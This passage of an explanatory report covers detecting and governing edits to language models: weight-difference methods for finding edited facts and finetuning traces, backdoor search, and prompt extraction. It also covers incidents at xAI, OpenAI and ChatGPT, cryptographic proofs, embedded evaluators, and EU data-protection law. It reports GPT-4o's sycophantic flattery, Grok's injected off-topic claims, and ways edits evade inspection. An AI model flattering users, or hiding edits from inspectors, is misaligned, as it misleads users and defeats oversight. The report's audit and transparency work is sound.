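where the columns of V are the directions that the rows of ΔW C₀ span. The score is the share of the key's length that lies in those directions. It is 1 if the key lies entirely within them and 0 if it is at right angles to all of them.

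In the toy layer, the rows of ΔW are (0.24, 0.32) and (0.12, 0.16). The first is twice the second, so the rank is 1 and there was one edit. Since C is the identity here, we can use the rows directly. Scaled to length 1, both become (0.6, 0.8), the edited subject's key. The edited subject scores 1, the similar subject with key (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96, and the one with key (0.8, −0.6) scores 0. If C were diagonal with entries 4 and 1, the rows of a ROME edit would be multiples of (0.15, 0.8), and multiplying by C would turn them back into multiples of (0.6, 0.8).

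Sun and colleagues tested their method on batches of up to 100 edits. With 100 MEMIT edits, it found 99% of the subjects in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 95% in GPT-J and 94% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The results for AlphaEdit were about as good, although EditScope could read almost nothing from AlphaEdit's matrices alone. An inspector doesn't need the editor's copy of C₀, because an estimate from 100 text samples worked about as well for MEMIT as one from 100,000.

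They also tried a simpler method that compared only the output logits of the two versions. For Llama with 100 edits, it found 68% of the subjects after MEMIT and 45% after AlphaEdit. With ten MEMIT edits, it found 96%, so outputs alone may be enough to identify the subjects of a small update.

The identity holds only for editing methods of this form. If the operator trained a LoRA adapter of rank 16, the difference in each matrix has rank at most 16, whether the training covered one fact or a thousand. An inspector who mistook the adapter for a MEMIT edit would miscount the edited facts.

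### Traces of finetuning

Researchers try to find out what a model's finetuning was about by comparing how the original and finetuned versions process the same text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran both versions on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They subtracted one model's middle-layer hidden states from the other's and averaged the differences across samples at each of the first five tokens.

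The average differences reflected the subject of the finetuning, even though the web text was unrelated to it. For a model trained on false facts about baking, translating the differences into tokens produced words such as "Culinary". Minder and colleagues also greatly amplified the differences and added them to the model's hidden states while it answered unrelated requests. When asked for a short joke, the model wrote about a cake baking method.

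They gave these results to an AI agent based on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to both versions. The agent identified the general subject of the training for 91% of 33 finetuned models, 20 of which had been trained on synthetic documents about false facts. An agent without the results did so for only 39%, even with fifty prompts. The agent with the results scored at least 4 out of 5, which required specifics, for only 30% of the models. In our example, an inspector might learn that the training was about German politics but not which name it inserted.

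Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can reduce its errors by always favoring baking. To test this, they reset the finetuned model's hidden states to their original values along the direction of the average difference. Predictions on the training documents became worse, as expected, but predictions on ordinary text improved in two of the three models tested.

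Adding ordinary web pages to the training data weakens the trace. One page for every ten documents reduced it substantially, and with equal numbers, as in Slocum and colleagues' method, no agent averaged a score above 2. Broad chat training left little or no trace, so an inspector may miss a single fact that a company adds as part of a large update.

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that works better on mixed data. It compares the logits of the two versions at every position in ordinary text, records the tokens whose logits rose most after finetuning, and counts how often each recurs. The method found more relevant tokens than that of Minder and colleagues at every mixture tested, including one with twice as many web pages as training documents. It requires the logits of both versions but no hidden states.

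*Diff Mining* can also sort the tokens into groups. One model had learned false facts about both cakes and comments in Python code. One group contained baking words in English and Chinese, another contained mostly coding terms, and a third contained almost entirely word fragments in capital letters, from the headings of the synthetic documents. A trace like this can show how someone made an edit as well as what it was about. In another test, the method found about a third of the models' hidden biases.

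*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the differences in words. The test models were trained to keep a word secret, and for most of them the description named that word, often without the model having to write anything. The paper leaves to future work cases where the purpose of the training is unknown, as it usually is in an audit. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) adapts the approach of Minder and colleagues to search for backdoors, hidden behaviors that a particular input triggers. One variant estimates how a difference in a middle layer would affect the last layer, instead of translating the difference directly into tokens.

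### When an edit should be hard to read

Some techniques meant to make edits cleaner also make them harder to find. AlphaEdit's protection of other facts leaves almost nothing for EditScope to detect, and the web pages that keep a new fact out of unrelated answers also weaken the trace in the hidden states. An inspector who finds no trace therefore can't conclude that nobody edited the model.

The original weights are therefore very useful to an inspector, but making them available can harm the people an edit was meant to protect. Suppose the developer of an open model removes a woman's phone number at her request, using a method like MEMIT, and publishes the new weights. Anyone who has the earlier version can subtract one set of weights from the other, check a list of names to see whose data the developer changed, and may then be able to get her number from the earlier version.

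Sun and colleagues point out that a regulator could use their method to check that an update contains only the corrections the developer announced, but an attacker could use it to find the information the developer wanted to remove. Whoever makes the edit can obscure its signature in the difference matrix, but that would hinder the regulator as well as the attacker.

In the chancellor example, the operator can publish the sentence about Merz and both versions of the weights without harming anyone, so this conflict doesn't arise. In the phone number example, a public record of the exact change would disclose the number that the edit was supposed to remove. Keeping the original weights so that someone can undo the edit also means keeping a copy of the model that may still contain the number.

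## Who can see, check and undo an edit in a deployed model

Most people who rely on a commercial model have neither its weights nor its token probabilities, so they can't run the tests described in the previous section. What they can find out about an edit depends on whether it was made in the prompt or the weights, and on their role. If a travel company builds a chatbot on a commercial model, the company that runs the model is the *provider*, the travel company is its *business customer*, and the travelers are the *users*. An *outside inspector* could be a regulator, an auditor or an academic researcher.

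When the chatbot starts answering "Friedrich Merz" instead of "Olaf Scholz", the new name may come from the system prompt, a retrieval store, the weights or an output filter. The table shows what each party can usually do if the model is closed, meaning that the provider does not share the weights.

| Where the change is | Provider | Business customer | User | Outside inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
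| System prompt | Can read, date and reverse changes to its own prompt | Can do the same for its own prompt, but may not see text that the provider adds | Can read it if the operator publishes it | Can read published versions, but needs server records to verify them |
| Retrieval store | Has full control if it runs the store | Has full control if it runs the store | Can check the passage if the chatbot shows its sources | Needs the store's contents as they were on the day of the answer |
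| Weights | Can compare, date and replace the files | Sees a version name, and can stay on an older version while the provider offers it | Can only notice different answers | Needs both weight files, or help from someone who has them |
| Output filter | Can read and remove the rule | Can do so for its own filter | May see text vanish or an error message | Can compare a product that has the filter with one that doesn't |

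A prompt edit is readable but usually hidden from users. An operator can make one within minutes, without releasing a new model, and undo it just as fast. A weight edit is unreadable, but it produces a new file that the provider can date and fingerprint.

### The change to Grok's prompt

In May 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, such as why companies find it hard to replace their software. According to xAI's explanation, reprinted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, someone got around the company's review process and made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI promised to publish its prompts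 on the code-sharing site GitHub, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It didn't name the person or publish the wording of the change.

xAI could date the edit almost to the minute, but users noticed it only because it made Grok's answers go off topic. A sentence in the prompt naming a different German chancellor would have affected only answers about German politics, and those answers would have looked normal. When a user asked about the edit, Grok produced an answer blaming a "rogue employee", but the experiments on explanations showed that a model's account of its own edits is weak evidence.

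Around the same time, Grok also gave an answer that cast doubt on the historical consensus about how many people were killed in the Holocaust. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), xAI didn't clarify at first whether this answer came from the same prompt change. This case is closer to editing a fact, and an outsider couldn't explain the answer just by knowing when the prompt changed. They would have needed the inserted text, or Grok's answers to the same question from the day before.

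It was the second such incident in a few months. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change in February, when Grok briefly censored some of its sources.

### An update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's problem in spring 2025 came from the weights. The company had trained a new version of GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, and this version turned out to be *sycophantic*: it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline:

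- **April 24 and 25.** OpenAI rolls out the new version.
- **April 27.** After two days of monitoring, it decides that the behavior is unacceptable. Late that night it changes the system prompt to reduce the harm.
- **April 28.** It begins to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours.

OpenAI could change the prompt faster, but changing the weights fixed the problem more fully. A user who compared ChatGPT's answers on Friday, Monday and Wednesday would have seen the effects of three different setups without knowing whether OpenAI had changed the prompt or the weights.

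OpenAI knew which version was running at any time, but it was less sure why that version misbehaved. The update combined several changes, meant among other things to make better use of feedback, memory and more recent data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One change rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Its automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had gone well. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy.

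Restoring the old weights undoes the whole update. If an update added a new chancellor's name but also caused an unwanted change of tone, going back to the previous weights would remove both. To get the name back, the provider would have to train again or put it in the prompt.

Users had little chance of following any of this as it happened. OpenAI didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had said too little. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement, lists refinements to both training and system prompts among the remedies. An outsider can't tell from the improved answers alone how much each kind of change contributed.

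### Names that ChatGPT wouldn't print

In late 2024, users who asked ChatGPT "Who is David Mayer?" saw it stop partway through its answer, delete what it had written and show an error message. According to the AI Incident Database, OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might withhold information about people to protect their privacy, and later said, "One of our tools mistakenly flagged this name".

The software developer Simon Willison (2024), in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, lists five other names with the same effect, among them the law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain. He also notes that the names caused no trouble in OpenAI's API, which developers use to send questions to the models from their own software. If training had made the model unable to write "David Mayer", the API should have failed too, provided it served the same model. The block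 was therefore very probably a filter in the ChatGPT apps, which also fits OpenAI's reference to a tool.

In this case outsiders located a change without special access, by asking two products the same question. They couldn't find out who had added the names, or when. Many of the people listed had complained that ChatGPT defamed them, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who settled with OpenAI out of court. The filter may therefore have been a quick way to stop false statements that the model could still produce. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reports that OpenAI fixed the problem with Mayer's name and left the other names blocked without explanation.

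A filter that replaced "Scholz" with "Merz" would be harder to spot, because it would cause no error message. The first sign of it might be its wrong answer about 2023.

### Published prompts

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) compared eight AI companies. Anthropic and xAI published system prompts for their main products, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba didn't. Anthropic's published prompts cover its website and mobile apps but not its API, and they leave out descriptions of the model's tools. xAI's collection includes text that xAI adds before API requests, so a business customer that writes its own system prompt doesn't control all the text that comes before the user's question.

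Neumann, Kirsten and colleagues (2025) examine this layering in *Position is Power*, where a provider, a business customer and an outside developer may each add instructions without seeing what the others wrote, and the user sees none of them. The researchers gave six commercial models descriptions of people from 50 demographic groups, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. The position alone changed how the models described people and what they decided about them. Someone inspecting a fact edit therefore needs to know the position of the sentence about Merz as well as its content. Neumann and colleagues argue that audits should include system prompts.

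Publishing the prompt works well when the operator keeps the published version up to date. In July 2025, users discovered that Grok 4, when asked "What do you think?", looked up what Elon Musk or xAI had said on the subject. xAI changed the prompt and published the edit. Willison quotes the new line, which tells the model to answer from its "independent analysis" instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. GitHub records the date of each change and the lines added or removed, so anyone could read this edit and see when xAI had published it.

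The same collection was incomplete in a more important case that month. Grok had been posting antisemitic remarks, and xAI's incident report blamed a prompt that told it not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this text appears nowhere in the history of the prompts xAI had published. The company was updating the collection by hand. Willison recommends that the software publish each prompt automatically when it goes into use. This would prevent forgotten updates, but outsiders would still have to trust xAI's software to publish the right text.

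Another way to check is to get the model to reveal its prompt and compare the result with the published version. *System Prompts Leaks* collects texts obtained this way, including some from OpenAI, Google and xAI models. These texts are useful leads but weak evidence of what the actual prompt says. In July 2025, Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version of Grok, seemed to refuse to show its prompt. Willison first took this for a deliberate block, then reported that it might be a display error. Another user did obtain a text, but Willison noted that Grok might have found the regular version's prompt through a web search.

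If users only want to know whether an answer depends on inserted text, the operator could tell them. Youssef and colleagues call informing users about edits a straightforward way to make such services more transparent. In our example, the chatbot could add a note that the chancellor's name comes from an update by the operator. The operator would have to write the note truthfully, and someone who secretly edits a prompt has no reason to do so.

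### Hashes, signatures and proofs

The basic tool for checking weights is a *hash*, a short string that a program computes from a file. If even one weight changes, the hash changes, and for the standard methods nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The developer can sign the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the developer signed it. A customer who downloads an open model can use this to confirm that nobody has edited the file since the developer released it.

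But the hash doesn't show what changed. A ROME edit to one fact and a year of further training both produce a new hash that looks unrelated to the old one. A signature identifies who approved the file, but it doesn't describe the change either.

Hashes work for prompts as well, and they let an operator commit to a text without publishing it. The operator adds a long random string to the text and publishes only the hash of the two together:

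commitment = H(text, random string)

An operator can keep a dated record of a sensitive edit without disclosing it to the public by publishing a hash of the edit's text combined with a random string. Later, the operator can show the text and the string to an inspector, who recomputes the hash and confirms that the text existed on the date of publication. Without the random string, anyone could compute the hash of a guess such as "The chancellor of Germany is Friedrich Merz" and look for a match. A ten-digit phone number would be just as easy to find, since a computer can quickly try all ten billion possibilities.

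Neither a hash nor a signature shows that the server actually uses the file. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) notes that a user can't currently check that an answer came from the model the developer names. A service that relays requests might have substituted a cheaper model, or an attacker might have altered the text in transit, and the user can't reliably tell from the answer alone. Anthropic proposes using a *zkSNARK*, a short cryptographic proof that someone carried out a computation correctly, which can keep parts of that computation secret. The provider commits to a model, then proves for each response that this model produced it.

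Anthropic has open-sourced its prototype, FlashProve. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that it has an overhead of 70 to 95 times, so a provider is unlikely to prove every answer soon.

A random sample could be enough for an audit. Suppose that a provider secretly uses another model for a share f of its answers, and an inspector demands proofs for n of them, chosen at random after the provider has sent them all. The chance of catching at least one substitution is

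1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f = 1% and n = 300, this is about 95%. The provider would need to be able to produce a proof afterwards for any answer the inspector picks.

Such a proof would reveal that someone had switched to an edited weight file without making a new commitment. If the provider had committed to the edited file from the start, the proof would still be valid. Because the proof covers only the model, an inspector who wants to rule out a prompt edit would also need commitments to the system prompt and to any passages the software retrieved.

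### Asking the same questions again

A user or customer without such proofs can still ask the same questions regularly and look for changes in the answers. Models usually pick tokens partly at random, so the answers vary even if nobody has changed anything, and each question needs to be asked several times in each check.

Suppose an inspector asks 1,000 questions ten times each in one week and again in the next. The chancellor question gets "Scholz" ten times, then "Merz" ten times. If nothing had changed, every way of dividing the 20 answers between the two weeks would be equally likely. There are 184,756 ways to do so, and two of them separate the names completely, so the probability is

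p = 2 / 184,756 ≈ 0.00001

With 1,000 questions, we would expect about 50 to have p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of questions, giving 0.00005, and the p-value for the chancellor question is still well below that. With only five answers a week, p would be 2/252, or about 0.008, which is above the corrected threshold.

Smaller shifts are much harder to detect. If the share of "Merz" answers rose from 50% to 60%, the inspector would need nearly 400 answers from each week to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, even when testing only this question at the ordinary threshold.

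The method's main weakness is that it finds only changes to facts on the list. An inspector who never asks about Germany won't notice the edit, however many answers they collect. The list also needs several wordings of each question, because rephrasing a question can bring back the old answer.

A changed answer also doesn't identify the place of the edit. Asking by different routes can narrow it down:

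- If the app answers "Merz" and the API answers "Scholz", the cause is probably the app's prompt or filter, unless the two use different versions of the model.
- If "Merz" appears only with web search turned on, the name probably comes from retrieved text.
- If every route gives "Merz", an edit to the weights is more likely, although a provider could also add the same text everywhere.

When a model searches the open web, its answer can change because a newspaper updated a page, even if neither the provider nor the customer edited anything. An answer can also become outdated without anyone changing anything, as in the Kretschmann example.

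### What outside assessors can look at

The remaining option is to let outside assessors work inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes how, until recently, outside testers often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Such a test would miss an edit made to the system prompt a month later. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both began to admit assessors for longer periods.

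Anthropic's arrangement is the broader one. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The company says it is doing this because it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, as some of the information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. The Ukrainian journalist Sizov (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот»*, quotes further terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

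Researchers with these tools could plausibly read a system prompt's history or ask for a comparison of two versions of a model. The architecture exception would be unlikely to stop them from reporting that a prompt contained a sentence about Merz. But METR's task is to assess risks, incidents and safety practices, and a model naming the wrong chancellor would be a low priority unless it was a sign of a wider failure, such as employees changing prompts without review.

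OpenAI's program is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, 2026, names four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms. Depending on the assignment, assessors may get model checkpoints (saved versions of the weights), source code, training data and monitoring systems. Those are the materials an inspector of weight edits would want. However, the first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use":

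| Assessor | Assignment at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models might covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it |
| Goodfire | Analysis of model internals to monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a planned test of its monitoring |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests |

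None of these assignments is to check what OpenAI changes in a released product. Apollo Research comes closest, because its access includes records of interventions in training. Its team of six will stay for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. A provider can edit a prompt at any time, so inspectors would need a log that continues to record changes after they leave.

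Assessors also have limited access to staff, which matters because an edit that bypassed the log may be known only to the people who made it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research's team has to involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with someone who contacts them and isn't on an approved list. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish the finding independently, though it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

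A more basic objection is that these agreements are voluntary. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time, and that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to the company to act as an auditor. Anthropic published its terms a month after the article appeared, and giving up the veto answers part of the criticism. The objection about withdrawal still stands, because a company that can end an inspection can do so just when an edit would be embarrassing.

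### A record for the chancellor edit

Whoever inspects the model, they need something to inspect. For the chancellor edit, a minimum record could start with these entries, whichever method the operator uses:

```
Fact        (Germany, chancellor, Olaf Scholz → Friedrich Merz)
True since  May 6, 2025; Scholz stays correct for 2023
Source      Record of the vote in the Bundestag
Author      The employee who wrote the change
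Approver    A second employee who reviewed it
In use      Start and end time for each product
Tests       Exact questions, with the answers before and after
Undo        The steps, and when someone last tried them
```

xAI's statement of May 2025 would fill in the start time and little else. The approver's line is worth having only if the software refuses any change without one, because the person who edited Grok's prompt simply went around the review. The tests should cover rewordings, dates and related facts, for the reasons given earlier.

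The rest of the record depends on the method:

| Method | Add to the record | What an outsider would check | How to undo the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The full prompt before and after, and which version each answer used | A random sample of answers against the dated versions | Restore the old text |
| Retrieval store | The sentence, its source, and the passages fetched for each answer | The store's contents on the date of the answer | Delete the sentence and any copies |
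| Weights | The triple or training documents, the method and settings, and the hashes of both files | Both files, and proof that the server uses the new one | Restore the old file, then reapply any later edits |
| Output filter | The rule, the products it covers, and each time it acted | The same question with the filter off | Delete the rule |

Keeping a record of a prompt edit takes almost no work, because the text is the edit, but proving that the model received it is difficult. An operator who edits weights has to keep a second large file and rerun the tests after each later edit. A request to change one name also doesn't fully describe how the model changed, since some edits damage other facts. The test results may be the only readable evidence of that damage, so the operator should keep them even when they show no problem, in case someone later asks when another answer, such as one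 about Germany, went wrong.

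## What the law asks when a model's facts are wrong or changed

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers statements about people, and the AI Act covers models and the products built on them. In the United States, the federal government sets conditions for the AI its agencies buy. None of these rules mentions knowledge editing, so we have to work out how each applies to it.

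The GDPR arguably covers even the chancellor example, because Merz and Scholz are people. Under Article 5(1)(d), a company that decides how to use personal data must keep it accurate and up to date, and take every reasonable step to correct or erase false data without delay. Article 16 gives people the right to have false data about them corrected, and Article 17 gives them the right to have their data erased under certain conditions. The company normally has one month to respond, and can take two more months if requests are complex or numerous.

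### Two complaints against OpenAI

The Austrian privacy organization noyb has filed two complaints about false statements in ChatGPT. The first, from April 2024, concerns a public figure whose date of birth the chatbot kept getting wrong. BusinessWorld's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* reports that OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date and told the man correction wasn't possible. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, the company could only block certain prompts.

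A date of birth is an ordinary fact triple, and researchers had been changing such facts in the weights of open models since at least 2021. So "not possible" was too strong as a general statement, though nobody outside OpenAI could say how well an edit would have worked on its models. OpenAI worded its privacy information more carefully. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Austria CSO files privacy complaint over ChatGPT misinformation* quotes a warning that OpenAI "may not be able to correct the inaccuracy in every instance", with an offer to remove the person from ChatGPT's output instead. noyb objects that people have a right to both correction and removal, and that OpenAI can't choose for them.

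The second complaint is more serious. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to the complaint (noyb, 2025), it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third, and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. Nobody had ever accused him of a crime, but the answer was right about his home town and about his having three sons. noyb asked the Norwegian data protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and "fine-tune" its model so that it gives accurate results about Holmen. It also asked for a limit on the use of his data during the investigation and suggested a fine.

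Neither complaint has led to a decision. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country of a company's main EU office usually leads cross-border cases, and OpenAI's main EU office is in Dublin. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows that the Austrian authority first tried to settle the 2024 case, then decided in September that it wasn't Austria's alone. The case reached a complaint-handling unit at Ireland's Data Protection Commission in January 2025. noyb had tried to keep the Holmen case from going to Ireland by arguing that the Dublin office was small, worked mainly on sales and had no real say over the model, but the Irish commission was leading that case by June 2025. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* still listed the first complaint as pending in October 2026, and noyb listed the second as pending in late November.

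Other cases offer little guidance. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, but the Court of Rome annulled the decision on March 18, 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The decision had been the only final one by a European authority about ChatGPT's launch period. Even if upheld, it wouldn't have settled how to correct a false answer, because its findings concerned the legal basis for training, information for users, a data breach and age checks.

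### Four remedies for one false answer

It is unclear what OpenAI would have to correct in the Holmen case. Jansen and Meyerdierks (2026), in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, point out that a model that invents a story isn't repeating a false document from its training data. They argue that whether an invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. The answer about Holmen gave his full name and read like a news summary, so it probably appears factual by their test.

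**A corrective prompt.** ChatGPT now searches the web, and by March 2025 it no longer called Holmen a murderer. Dawn (2025) reports noyb's view that the false information is still in the system. The search results act as an in-context edit, much like a corrective prompt, but suitable results are harder to find for a private person than for a chancellor. A line in the system prompt would be more dependable, but it would have to connect Holmen's name with the accusation to deny it, and anyone who obtained the prompt could read it. A business customer's product might not include the line.

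OpenAI could add an output filter that stops ChatGPT from printing Holmen's name, much as it did with the names discussed in the previous section. The filter would block the false story in ChatGPT, but also any true answer about him or someone else with the same name. It would remove information without correcting any, and noyb objects to substituting removal for correction. A narrower filter could look for his name together with words about crime, but it might miss the story if it were reworded or in another language.

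A weight edit is close to what noyb requested. Choosing the new answer is difficult because, for a private person, the right reply is that the model has no reliable information. OpenAI could train the model to give that reply, then test it with many questions about Holmen, including some that describe him without naming him. It would also have to check that the model still answers correctly about people with similar names and about real murder cases. Even then, someone might recover the old answer, as researchers have done with edited open models.

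A company can remove a person's data from the training set and retrain the model. This suits cases where the model has memorized something like a phone number. It is less suitable for Holmen's case, because there may be no false document to remove, and a model trained on less information about him might be more likely to generate false claims. The retrained model would need the same tests as an edited one.

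French guidance comes closest to ranking these remedies. *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2024), from the French data protection authority CNIL, tells developers to consider retraining unless it would be disproportionate, and lets them retrain periodically to handle several requests at once. PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR* reports that where retraining is disproportionate, CNIL expects robust filters or other measures on the output. CNIL prefers general rules against producing personal data over a blacklist of names.

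The current version, CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026), puts more weight on the difficulties. It describes retraining as costly and delicate, and filters as imperfect. Whether a response is proportionate depends on the risk to the person and the remedy's cost to the company. CNIL's examples of harm include a model wrongly attributing criminal conduct to someone, so Holmen would have a stronger claim to an expensive remedy than someone whose birthday the model gets wrong.

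CNIL also advises developers to query the model for information about the person, and suggests they may ask the person for the prompts that produced it. This resembles the test record proposed in the previous section. The developer needs to find out whether the answer came from the model or from a search or document store, because another company may be responsible for the store. The developer should also tell the person whether it applied the request to the training data, the model or both.

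### Whether the data has to leave the weights

If a model contains no personal data, a person can only demand changes to what goes in and what comes out. Hamburg DPA's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from the German city-state's data protection authority, takes this position. The argument has four steps:

1. A model splits the name "Mia Müller" into tokens such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which identifies anyone.
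2. Training turns texts into weights that capture how tokens relate to each other, and doesn't keep the texts.
3. The EU's highest court has treated items such as IP addresses and vehicle numbers as personal data because their function is to point to a particular person or object. Tokens and their relationships don't have that function.
4. Getting training data out of a model takes expertise and access to the original data for comparison, and may be illegal. This may be more effort than the law expects us to consider.

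The first step proves little, since the separate letters in a written file don't identify anyone either. Editing experiments also make it hard to see weights as only general language patterns, because an edit can change the employer a model names for Tim Cook while leaving its answers for most other people alone. The fourth step is stronger for deliberate attacks than for ordinary questions, and Holmen only had to type his name to get the murder story. But his case also supports Hamburg in one respect, since the story may not have existed anywhere until the model wrote it.

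The Hamburg authority adds that nobody can make targeted changes to a model's parameters without risking how the whole model works. As evidence it cites an Anthropic demonstration in which a chatbot kept talking about the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic had deliberately strengthened that concept in every conversation, so the demonstration isn't a fair test of a careful edit to one fact. The collapse of models after many ROME or MEMIT edits would have been better evidence, although AlphaEdit did less damage.

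In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, considers that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even though they look nothing like the original text. Authorities have to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely, for every person in its training data, that someone could extract their data directly from the model or obtain it through questions, even by accident.

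An output filter is a weaker legal remedy because the EDPB wants authorities to consider direct access to the model too. A filter can reduce what users obtain through questions, but it doesn't affect someone who has the weights. Authorities may therefore reach different conclusions about a public model and an internal one. If an open model and a closed model contain the same phone number, the developer of the open one has the harder case to make, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the filter.

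The EDPB mentions filters, unlearning and other removal techniques as extra safeguards that can help a company justify its use of personal data, but it doesn't present them as a complete answer to a demand for correction. If a developer trained a model on unlawfully processed data, an authority could order the developer to delete part of the dataset or, where that isn't possible and the measure is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model.

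CNIL follows the EDPB and considers that large language models trained on public sources generally contain personal data. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and argues that the rights to access, correction and erasure extend to information embedded in the model. Germany's federal data protection authority, the BfDI, was still gathering evidence when it asked developers, in its *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models*, what they do when someone requests a correction.

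Courts have split on a similar question in copyright law. Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* (2025) compares two rulings from November 2025, neither of which decides what counts as personal data. A Munich court found that OpenAI's model contained reproductions of song lyrics, which it output almost word for word in response to simple prompts. A week earlier, the English High Court had found that the weights of Stability AI's model stored no copies of the works used in training. The law firm prefers the English view and expects the EU's highest court to settle the matter.

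Blocking or correcting the output may be enough for an invented story, provided it works in every product and for every likely wording. The weights may hold no separate record of the story to remove. But a memorized phone number remains a risk for as long as someone can extract it. The EDPB's approach handles both cases better than Hamburg's because it depends on what people can obtain from the model. However, the EDPB set out this approach in an opinion, and the Irish commission hasn't yet applied it to either noyb complaint.

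The GDPR may change. noyb's *EU Member States plan "digital expropriation" of Europeans* describes a proposed article that would make it much easier to use personal data for AI. EU governments were still negotiating the article on September 21, 2026. noyb's criticism is about permission to use the data, which is separate from the duty to keep it accurate.

### How the AI Act treats a modified model

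The AI Act distinguishes a *model* from the *system* built around it, such as a chatbot. Weights are part of the model, while a system prompt, a retrieval store or an output filter is part of the system.

Under Article 53, which has applied since August 2, 2025, the provider of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation up to date and show it to the authorities on request. The documentation includes the model's design, training methods, data, computing resources and test results. The provider also has to tell companies that build on the model about its abilities and limits, and publish a summary of the training content. Most providers of free, open models are exempt from the duties to document the model and inform those companies. These requirements concern the model and its training as a whole, so a provider could probably meet them without separately documenting the edit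 about Merz.

A company that edits someone else's model may also become a provider. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explain that this happens when a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator, the Commission uses computing power:

compute for the modification > ⅓ × compute for the original training

We can check this for synthetic document finetuning, which uses far more text than the other editing methods described here. A common estimate for training compute is

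compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

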